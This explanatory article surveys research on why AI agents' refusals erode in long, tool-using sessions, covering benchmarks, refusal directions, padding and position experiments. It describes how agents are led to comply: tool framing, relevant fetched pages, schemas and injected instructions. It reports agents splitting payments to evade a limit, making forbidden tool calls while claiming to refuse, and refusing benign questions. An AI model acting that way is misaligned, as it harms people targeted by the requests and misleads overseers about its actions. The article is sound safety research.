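# Why AI agents' refusals can weaken in long tool-using contexts

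## What does it mean for an agent's refusal to erode?

Large language models write text piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text before it. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Many of these models now run as agents, which means a surrounding program lets the model call tools such as web search or email, read the results, and act again. A refusal erodes when a model declines a harmful request in a fresh conversation but goes along with the same request when different text surrounds it, even though the model itself has not changed.

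OpenAI has acknowledged a version of the problem in ordinary chat. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in distress, the company said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that, on internal tests built from long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

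Both statements concern conversation without tools. For agents, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which says the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs until it trained them for this. Long sessions differ from short ones in many ways, and company statements like these do not identify which difference is responsible. Controlled experiments try to identify it, but their results disagree, partly because the experiments vary different things.

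### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

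Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up, takes 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Descriptions of its three tools, which read files, search the mailbox and send email, take another 700. The property manager asks, in 30 tokens, which tenants are behind on the March rent and wants a reminder drafted. The model calls the file tool, and the program appends the 6,000-token rent ledger. The model then searches the mailbox for tenants who have already explained a late payment, which returns 3,000 tokens of email. By the time the model writes the reminder, its context, meaning everything it reads before producing that output, has grown to just over 10,000 tokens, and the manager's request makes up 0.3% of them. The full record of the session, from the first message to the last, is called the trajectory.

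All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, with labels marking where each item came from. OpenAI's interface uses four roles, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Tool outputs have their own label. The model learns in training how much weight to give the labels, and no physical barrier separates a tenant's email from the manager's instruction.

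The manager's early request also stays in the sequence, because in Bolin's account each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one and adds material after it. The exception is compaction. When the conversation exceeds a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items.

Models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each layer contains multiple attention heads. For each token it processes, a head assigns weights that add up to one across all tokens up to that point, then blends information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The ledger and the manager's request therefore compete for a fixed total. If a head spread its attention evenly, the request would receive 0.3% of it. But trained heads do not spread attention evenly and can put most of their weight on a few distant words, so the length of the context does not by itself determine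 how much a request counts. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) uses the term "context dilution" for the hypothesis that accumulating tool outputs bury the harmful intent of an earlier request.

### Where the harmful request stands

Suppose someone wants the letting agency's agent to pose as the tenants' bank and email them to ask for their passwords. That request, or a rule against it, can enter the trajectory in four places.

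In a request-first session, the manager asks for the fraudulent email in the opening message. The agent may refuse at once. If it starts work instead, the ledger and the mailbox results come between the request and the writing of the email. Takehi and colleagues tested this arrangement with models that read both text and images. In their tests, the user sends a picture with a harmful question, and the outputs of zoom or text-recognition tools come between the question and the answer.

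In a request-last session, the manager asks for the fraudulent email only after the agent has handled the rent reminders and several other routine jobs. The harmful request therefore comes right before the agent's decision, however long the session has been. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) used this order in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, placing 0 to 20 completed tasks before the harmful one. They call this number the depth. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested both orders by placing padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text or unrelated task descriptions, none of which the agent had produced or worked through.

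The request can also sit inside a tool output. The manager asks only for a rent reminder, but one email in the search results contains a line instructing any AI that reads it to collect the tenants' passwords. This is an indirect prompt injection. The manager has done nothing wrong, so the agent should ignore the planted line and finish the reminder. Counting refusals would therefore not measure whether the agent responded correctly.

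An agent can break a standing rule without receiving a harmful request. The agency's instructions forbid sending tenants' bank details to outsiders, and forty steps later a routine job, such as forwarding the ledger to a contractor, would break that rule. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents read a file of eight rules at turn 2 and checked compliance at points between turns 5 and 25.

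The source of a rule can matter as well as its position. *Unfinished-Bench* (November 2026), which tests agents by repeatedly prompting them to continue, includes a grant payment that needed two signatures and had only one. When the rule was in an internal document, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, then released the money through a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule, the model followed it through six further prompts. This is only one pair of runs with a small model, but it shows why an experiment should not change a rule's position and source at the same time.

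Extra context pushes the request further from the decision in the request-first session, but in the request-last session it changes only what comes before the request. Refusals could therefore fall with length in one arrangement and rise in the other without the two results contradicting each other. Whether the agent has tools is another variable, since a tool description can change behavior before any tool has returned anything.

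### AgentHarm and the measures

Much of the evidence uses one benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four variants, with or without detailed instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, for a total of 440 variants. A task requires between two and eight different tools. The tools are harmless imitations that return prepared results, so an agent can "send" a fraudulent email without anyone receiving it. Every harmful task also has a benign counterpart on the same topic to test the agent's ability.

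AgentHarm puts the harmful task at the start of the session, and the user sends nothing further. The only later context is the tool outputs the task requires, so studies of long contexts add their own material around the task. Hadeliya and colleagues count 176 samples in the public test set, built from 44 distinct tasks in eight categories, and they ran the easiest variant of each task. Agreement between studies that use this set is weaker support than agreement between studies with independent tasks.

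Researchers score the results in several ways:

- **Refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Refusal failure rate, which Takehi and colleagues use, is the remainder: a model that declines 80 of 100 requests has a refusal rate of 80% and a refusal failure rate of 20%.
- **Harm score** is AgentHarm's grade from 0 to 1 for how much of the harmful task the agent completed. Mostly handwritten checks award partial credit, for example for calling the right tools in the right order.
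- **Safety rate** is the share of cases in which a judge finds no harmful action. Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each whole trajectory and decide whether the agent performed or intended to perform one.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which an attack gets the harmful result. For prompt injection, that means the agent carried out the planted instruction.

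These measures can disagree. AgentHarm's refusal judge reads all of an agent's messages, because some agents refuse only after several tool calls. Such a run counts as a refusal even if the early calls already completed part of the task. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared what five models wrote in chat with what they did when they had tools, and found that when a model refused in chat, it frequently still made the matching tool call. An agent can also get a good safety rate without refusing, for instance by misunderstanding the task and doing something harmless.

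Harm scores need particular care in long contexts, where models often become less competent. If a refused task scores zero, then

H = (1 − r) × s

where H is the average harm score, r is the refusal rate and s is the average score on the tasks that the agent did not refuse. (The formula is approximate, since an agent that refuses midway can keep partial credit.) Take an invented agent that faces 100 harmful tasks, first in a short context and then in a long one that might affect it in any of three ways:

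| Case | Tasks refused | Average score on the rest | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Long context, more refusals | 60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Long context, less ability | 20 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Long context, no refusals and much less ability | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The harm score halves in all three long contexts. In the last, the agent has stopped refusing, but anyone who looked only at the harm score would record an improvement. Scores on the benign tasks help separate the cases, because a loss of ability should lower them too.

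When Hadeliya and colleagues added 200,000 tokens of random padding after the task, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to about 40%, and its score on benign tasks fell from 80% to 40%. In the formula, the extra refusals would cut the harm score to about 63% of its former level, and the lost ability would halve what remained, leaving about a third. The harm score did fall to about a third, so lost ability accounts for at least as much of the drop as refusal does. The researchers also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals.

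Developers now report AgentHarm results themselves. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a "violation rate" of 0.30 on AgentHarm without jailbreaks (added text meant to defeat refusals). The rate was 0.00 on xAI's own collection of harmful chat requests. The card does not specify whether 0.30 is a share of tasks or an average harm score, and the two collections contain different requests, so the difference between the rates does not cleanly measure the effect of tools. The card also lists an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The card does not report how the AgentHarm rate changes as a session gets longer.

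### The refusal direction

Behavioral scores record what an agent did. For models whose internals are open to inspection, researchers can also look for a signal of refusal inside the model. At every token position a model carries an activation, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations in 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

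r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), v = r / ‖r‖

Here v is the refusal direction r, scaled to length one. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along v, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless instructions, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore helps cause refusal.

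The projection R = ⟨h, v⟩ measures how strongly an activation h points in the direction v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measure R at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its reply. For example, if activations had two entries instead of the thousands in a real model, the average might be (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). R is then 5.2 for the harmful average and 0.2 for the harmless average. If a harmful request that normally produced (5, 2) instead produced (3, 1) after a long run of tool outputs, its R would fall from 5.2 to 3.0, closer to the harmless average.

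Later work has computed more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) computed two directions. Their harm direction contrasted harmful requests with benign ones, as the 2024 method did, while their refusal direction contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it carried out. A fall in R, as originally defined, could therefore mean either that the model registers less harm in the request or that it registers the harm and complies anyway.

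## How much refusal is lost when a model is merely given tools?

An agent far into a long session has read much more text than a chatbot answering its first question, but it also has tools, so the difference in how often they refuse shouldn't be attributed to length alone. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early sign that tools matter. In 2024, a browser agent running on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the prompts, although the same model refused those requests in chat. That comparison changed the tools, the wording and the amount of text at once, while newer studies change fewer things at a time.

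### From chatbot to agent in steps

Rodríguez and colleagues took AgentHarm's harmful requests, left the text of each request alone, and changed what surrounded it. At first the model had no tools and answered in prose. Next, a system prompt told it that it was an autonomous assistant with tools, though it had none. Then the researchers showed it seven general tools, such as email and money transfer, along with the functions that the harmful task required, but still asked for an answer in prose. Finally, they told it to carry out the task with the tools. They tested eight open-weight models, and these are the percentages of harmful requests that each refused:

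| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools shown, prose requested | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
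| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The agent prompt alone made little difference. Showing the tools accounted for between 35% and 88% of each model's total drop in refusals, before anyone told the model to use them. Some of that came from encouragement in the system prompt to issue tool calls, but showing the tools still accounted for 23% to 62% without it. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Takehi and colleagues measured only about 4 points in their tests with images.

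Suppose a researcher testing the effect of length finds that Llama-3.1-8B refuses 5% of harmful requests late in a long agent session. That is 89 points below its refusal rate of 94.1% in plain chat, but the model already refuses only 9.6% as an agent with a short context. The added length would therefore account for fewer than 5 points of the drop.

The plain-chat figures need some care, though, because by the same scoring rule the models in plain chat also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's benign counterparts. Some of the refusal that disappeared may therefore have been general caution. The scoring also changed when tools were added, from a judge model identifying refusals to the researchers checking whether the model had called the harmful function.

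Rodríguez and colleagues did not hold length fixed either, because the tool descriptions added text and they had no condition with the same amount of neutral text. Refusal stayed about the same with the longer agent prompt, which is some evidence against length as the explanation. They also let the models run whole tasks over several turns. Refusal rates then differed from the single-exchange rates by about 6 points on average, rising in four models and falling in the other four. The prompts and tool lists also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no general decline in refusal over a short session.

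### Which part of the agent's context matters

An agent's tool specifications give each tool's name, purpose and inputs, usually in a nested, machine-readable format called a schema. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these specifications lower refusal more than the rest of the agent's context does. They took 400 harmful requests and had another model write a benign version of each, with as few changes as possible. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

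To find the cause, the researchers added the parts of the agent's context one at a time and measured how well an internal signal separated harmful requests from benign ones. The signal was each new request's projection onto a refusal direction, which they computed from chat prompts using the method of Arditi and colleagues. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

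| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompt and request | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool specifications as schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent context, specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
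| Full agent context, nonsense words in the schemas | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat prompt padded to the length of the full agent context | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The last row is the length control that Rodríguez and colleagues lacked. Padding the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions reproduced about 6% of the full agent context's effect on the internal signal in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 30% in Qwen. Length therefore caused some of the drop, but most of it came from something else. Pan and colleagues report only the internal signal for this control, not how often the models refused with the padded prompt.

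The format of the tool schemas mattered more than their meaning. Rewriting the schemas as plain text restored much of the separation, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense did little. The plain-text version was also shorter, which could explain a good part of the recovery in Qwen but very little in Llama. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action. Counteracting the schemas' average effect on the activations brought back some refusals, and they built a defense on the same finding.

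The loss also depends on the agent. Qwen3-8B refused 11% of AgentHarm's harmful requests in Pan and colleagues' agent and 35% in Rodríguez and colleagues' agent. A test of how context length affects refusal therefore needs its own short-context baseline, with the same tools and system prompt, because a baseline from another study could be off by more than the effect of length.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

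The weaker separation in Pan and colleagues' results seems to suggest that models with tools represent a request as less harmful, rather than representing it as just as harmful and complying anyway. Pan and colleagues describe the result as a weaker refusal signal, but the direction they used is the kind that Rodríguez and colleagues call a harm direction.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that a direction computed from chat prompts was worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones once tools were present. For Llama-3.1-8B, its score fell from 0.947 to 0.809. A new direction computed from the prompts with tools scored 0.892 on those same prompts, so most of the information about harm was still there, in a somewhat different form.

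All eight models needed a higher harm reading, meaning a larger projection on a common harm direction, to refuse a request with tools than in chat. Suppose a model refuses in chat whenever the reading is above 1, but with tools only when it is above 4. It would then refuse a request with a reading of 3 in chat but comply with tools, even though the reading is the same. In the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates with and without tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The size of the shift in threshold is uncertain because five of the models refused so consistently in chat that their refusal threshold there lay below the readings of all the harmful requests.

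Tools also lowered the harm readings for most requests. To check whether this drop was specific to harm, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how far the activations shifted along 400 random directions. The shift along the harm direction was no larger than the shift along a typical random one. A lower harm reading in an agent context can therefore reflect a general change in the activations.

*Behavior Beyond Text* gives further reason to separate the two explanations. Adding tools weakened the signal along a similar direction in four of five models. The fifth, Llama-3.1-70B, showed no significant drop but still made unsafe tool calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. For Qwen3-14B, restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 24% of unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call.

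Even when a model with tools refuses a request, its refusal can be easier to break than in chat. For each model, Rodríguez and colleagues selected 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated attack that searches for text to append to the request. Within 40 steps, the attack broke 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with tools and none in chat. The gap was much smaller for Ministral-3-8B, with 100% broken with tools and 92% in chat. The attack tried to produce a tool call when the model had tools and a compliant opening phrase in chat, so the two searches may not have been equally hard.

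### Changes in wording

Some of the largest reported losses come from experiments that also reword the request. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared 1,040 pairs of prompts, each with one that stated a harmful request directly and one that expressed the same intent as a series of tool operations. With the tool version, refusal rates fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

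The effect depended on the type of harm. The models complied more than half the time with requests involving fraud and discrimination, which can be broken into steps that each look legitimate. Refusal rates stayed high for hate speech, where the harm is in the words themselves. A judge model confirmed that in nearly all the pairs, the direct request and the one spelled out as several operations had the same intent. This check did not control for length, though, and the spelled-out requests were probably longer.

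Wording also changed in *Behavior Beyond Text*, where only the tool-enabled prompts named specific tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure does not show that it chose its actions well.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B using identical wording with and without tools. The models were given a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at a time or splitting a payment to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer. The model declined in chat, but with tools it sent two payments of $1,000.

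With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of ordinary scenarios, and Mistral in none. When the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rates were 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. A chatbot cannot transfer money, so the test compares what a model wrote without tools to what it did with them. The test also concerns a rule within an otherwise legitimate job, which a model may treat differently from a plainly harmful request. Yu and colleagues had no length-matched control.

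### What the system prompt can change

Cartagena and Teixeira's results show how much an agent's behavior can vary when its tools stay the same. Their models had tools in every run, so the results cannot show how much adding tools reduces refusal. Six models received requests for confidential data in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and most of the requests included a jailbreak. The researchers used a neutral system prompt, a version with three added sentences about checking authorization and protecting private data, and a version with three added sentences urging the model to call tools first and use them all.

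GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% when safety sentences were added, and 16% when sentences encouraging tool use were added instead. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 80%, 95% and 74%. The two additions are of similar length, so the 57-point difference between them for GPT-5.2 must come from their content.

Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. When the prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek V3.2 avoided forbidden calls more often, rising from 21% to 50%, largely because it called tools less often.

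Cartagena and Teixeira also counted runs in which a model refused in its final message but had made a forbidden call. They found 219 with the safety sentences in place. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. These counts overstate how often a model's actions contradicted its refusal, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. An agent that opened a file, saw what was in it and then declined to share it would be included.

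### Relevant pages and the amount of text

When an agent uses a tool, the output enters its context. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studied the effect of this with a tool that fetches web pages. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages on the same topics, ranging from safety warnings to instructions. GPT-4o graded the responses of eight open-weight models on a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

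The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant one. Even pages that opposed the harmful act raised it to 2.25. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page on how to respond to one. With irrelevant pages the average was 1.72, slightly lower than without a page. Some of those pages described how to make drugs or attack cash machines, so harmful material on an unrelated topic did not have the same effect.

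Those irrelevant pages did not match the relevant ones in length, but Nawal and colleagues ran a smaller test with pages that did. They measured the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals, using 50 requests for each of two models:

| Page in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Relevant safety page | 18% | 30% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

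The unrelated page lowered the probability by 6 and 13 points, and the relevant page lowered it by 65 and 62, so relevance mattered far more than the amount of text. The test probably exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers chose requests for which a relevant safety page had already made the response more harmful. It also used only a single page, so much larger amounts of text could still have an effect.

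In six models, relevant pages raised the average harmfulness grade by 0.92, and 400-word summaries of the same pages still raised it by 0.58. Six closed models also became more harmful after reading relevant safety pages, but the increase was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Using a tool does not always make a model's responses more harmful. When the models used one to fetch irrelevant pages, their responses were no more harmful than in plain chat. This may be because fetching a page could not carry out the harmful request, whereas the functions in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests could. But that would not explain why schemas full of nonsense words weakened the internal signal in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

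Nawal and colleagues also varied when the model fetched the page. The average grade was 2.66 when the harmful request came first and the model then fetched a relevant page. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the same page before receiving the request, and seven of the eight models did better in this order. The researchers attribute the difference to commitment, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun to act on it. The request's position could also play a part, since it comes before the page in one arrangement and after it in the other.

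## Does adding long text make an agent refuse less, and does its position matter?

When a model fetches a page after receiving a harmful request, its context gets longer, but it has also started to act on the request. To isolate the effect of length, researchers keep the tools and the request the same and add padding, text that serves only to make the context longer. Two studies from late 2025 did this and also moved the request from one end of the text to the other. Their results suggest opposite effects of position, partly because the studies measured different things.

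### Padding around an agent's task

Hadeliya and colleagues gave AgentHarm tasks to four models and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. They used the easiest version of each task, which all four models could complete without padding, so task difficulty was unlikely to explain failures with padding. In the main runs, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context limit in tokens | Refusals without padding | Refusals with the most padding | Score on benign tasks |
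|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% | About 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% | About 10% or about 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | 10% to 20% in most categories | Jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high | No decrease | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The same paper gives two refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section gives half of the original 80%, or about 40%. The rate therefore fell by about 70 or 40 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

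Even a 70-point fall in refusals would not have led Grok 4 Fast to complete more harmful tasks, because by then it could do almost nothing. Its performance broke down between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it scored zero on benign tasks. However, a model that lost its refusals in the same way but could still work at that length would complete the harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast also refused some benign tasks, so part of its original 80% refusal rate may have been general caution.

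GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, refused more often as padding increased to 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens, a length Hadeliya and colleagues tested only on this model, its refusal rate fell, although its ability had continued to decline. Its scores on harmful and benign tasks were about the same at that length.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most informative of the four models because it kept most of its ability to do the tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its harm score rose slightly, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a slight drop in refusals caused this. Closer to the context limit, its refusals jumped and its harm score returned to about where it had started. It refused none of the disinformation or copyright tasks, with or without padding.

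GPT-5's refusals did not decrease with up to 150,000 tokens of padding, the most that Hadeliya and colleagues could give it. GPT-5 often declined by proposing a harmless alternative. The judge for the other three models was GPT-4.1-nano, itself one of the three, and it missed such refusals. The team therefore used GPT-4o to judge GPT-5 and told it to count these answers as refusals. Because the judges differed, comparing GPT-5's refusal rate with those of the other models is unreliable, but comparing each model with itself at different lengths is still reasonable.

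The results also differed by type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano began refusing more often at around 50,000 tokens for financial fraud and illegal activities, earlier than for other categories. But no category was the most affected in every model, and the 44 tasks were spread over eight categories, so each had only five or six tasks.

### Refusals with other causes

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. One possible trigger is their padding. The sample they print mixes capitalized words in several languages with scraps of code, and a model that receives 200,000 tokens of this after a task might decline because the input makes no sense.

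Models decline harmless questions more often in long contexts. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models about an invented universe of star systems, guilds and creatures, described in 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of text. Some questions contained an error, such as the wrong diameter for a star, which the model was supposed to correct. As the text grew, the models still seldom accepted the error, but they declined to answer more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000.

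No question in Eliav's test involved harm. Many of the answers he counted as refusals only stated that there was not enough information, which a judge looking for safety refusals might not count. His result makes the suspicion about GPT-4.1-nano plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also shows that a rising refusal rate in a long context is weak evidence of greater caution unless the researchers also report refusals of benign tasks at the same length.

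Another possible cause is the separate filters that companies offering models online may use to block requests or responses. Hadeliya and colleagues reached GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI and the other three models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and they could not separate the filters' effects from the models' own behavior. Length could affect a filter differently from a model, for example if the filter checks only part of a very long prompt.

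*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, counts a model's explicit refusals separately from stops by the provider's filter. For GPT-5.6 Terra working as a coding agent, the mix of the two depended on whether the agent kept its context from earlier phases of the work, which a single refusal rate would not have shown.

### Refusing after the work has begun

An agent can also refuse too late. Suppose the letting agency's agent, asked to pose as the tenants' bank, first searches the mailbox to find out which bank each tenant uses and then declines to send the email. AgentHarm counts this as a refusal, but the agent has already collected information that the person behind the request wanted.

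Hadeliya and colleagues define a delayed refusal as one that comes after at least one tool call. Only a small percentage of refusals in their tests were delayed. They suggest that the early steps of many tasks look harmless on their own, so a model will run a search but refuse to post the result on social media. This would explain why delayed refusals happen at all, but it applies equally to short contexts.

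With longer padding, delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues take this as a sign that long contexts weaken a model's ability to spot harm early, forcing it to rely on later safeguards. Grok's falling refusal rate fits the first part of that reading, but a rising share of delayed refusals isn't enough to show that the model relies more on later safeguards. For example, an invented agent might refuse 80 of 100 tasks, 76 immediately and 4 after a tool call. If padding cuts the immediate refusals to 36 and leaves the delayed ones at 4, the delayed share doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the later safeguards stop no more tasks than before and the agent goes ahead with 40 more tasks.

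On either reading, someone who checks only an agent's first or final response will miss tool calls in between. The harm score counts those calls through partial credit.

### A harmful question before or after long text

The clearest evidence that harmless text can reduce refusals comes mostly from models without tools. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. They placed each request before a long, harmless text on a related subject. A trained classifier then decided whether the response fulfilled the request, which gives these attack success rates:

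| Model | Request alone | Request followed by long text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Llama's rate more than doubled, while Gemini's increase was about five requests out of 80. Shah and colleagues also measured how often a response did not begin with a standard refusal phrase. By this measure, Mistral refused less and less as the text grew, but its attack success rate fell slightly because it became less able to fulfill the requests. As with Grok 4 Fast, though to a lesser degree, the change in Mistral's refusals did not match the change in harm.

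Counting opening phrases is a crude way to detect refusal, because a response that summarizes the text instead of answering the request would count as compliance. The classifier addresses this by checking whether the response is harmful. When both measures rise, as they did for Llama and Qwen, the model is refusing less and still producing harmful answers.

Shah and colleagues then fixed the length at 20,000 tokens and varied the position of the request. As the request moved from the beginning of the text to the end, Llama refused steadily more often and attacks succeeded steadily less often. Qwen also produced the most harm when the request came first, but it refused least and produced the least harm when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the text. Shah and colleagues conclude that Qwen often failed to detect a request in the middle, so it neither refused nor helped.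 When the request was at the end, Qwen detected it and was more likely to refuse.

They repeated the comparison with a browser agent running on GPT-4o, this time without padding. They moved the harmful goal from near the start of the agent's prompt to the end and kept the rest the same, including the description of the current web page and the list of the agent's previous actions. The agent carried out more harmful tasks when the goal was near the start, both for plainly worded requests and for three kinds of attack prompt.

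This small experiment is closer to a working agent's situation than anything else in the paper, because the text between the goal and the decision was the kind that browser agents normally read. The total content did not change, so length cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment covers only one model from 2024, and Shah and colleagues report only attack success for it, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from refusals.

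They also mention early experiments in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request appeared within a long agent trajectory. They give no numbers, and a trajectory differs from a direct request in more than its length.

### Why would an early request be harder to refuse?

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Qwen were more likely to refuse a harmful request when it came last. This doesn't fit well with one of several explanations the paper offers, that models pay more attention to a goal at the beginning and give less priority to instructions that arrive late. If that were the main reason, the models would tend to neglect a harmful request that came last, but refusing it requires noticing both the request and the harm.

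Elsewhere the paper proposes nearly the reverse, that models give more weight to nearby text as they write. This fits the finding that refusals were stronger when the request came at the end. But if distance weakened every effect of an early request equally, the model should also get worse at carrying the request out. Instead, Llama's attack success was highest when the request was farthest away. For the explanation to hold, distance would have to weaken refusal more than it weakens the model's grasp of the task.

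Their other explanation would account for that imbalance. In safety training, a refusal typically comes immediately after a harmful request. A model may therefore have learned to refuse in that case but not when thousands of tokens separate the request from its response, even though it can still follow an instruction across the same distance. This explanation fits the results on position best, but Shah and colleagues did not test it. A test would require training models on refusals that come after long text and checking whether the effect of position shrinks.

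Neither distance nor training explains why the subject of the text would matter, since unrelated text separates the request from the response just as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model also attends to related text, leaving less attention for the harmful request. They did not measure attention, so evidence about what happens inside a model has to come from other experiments.

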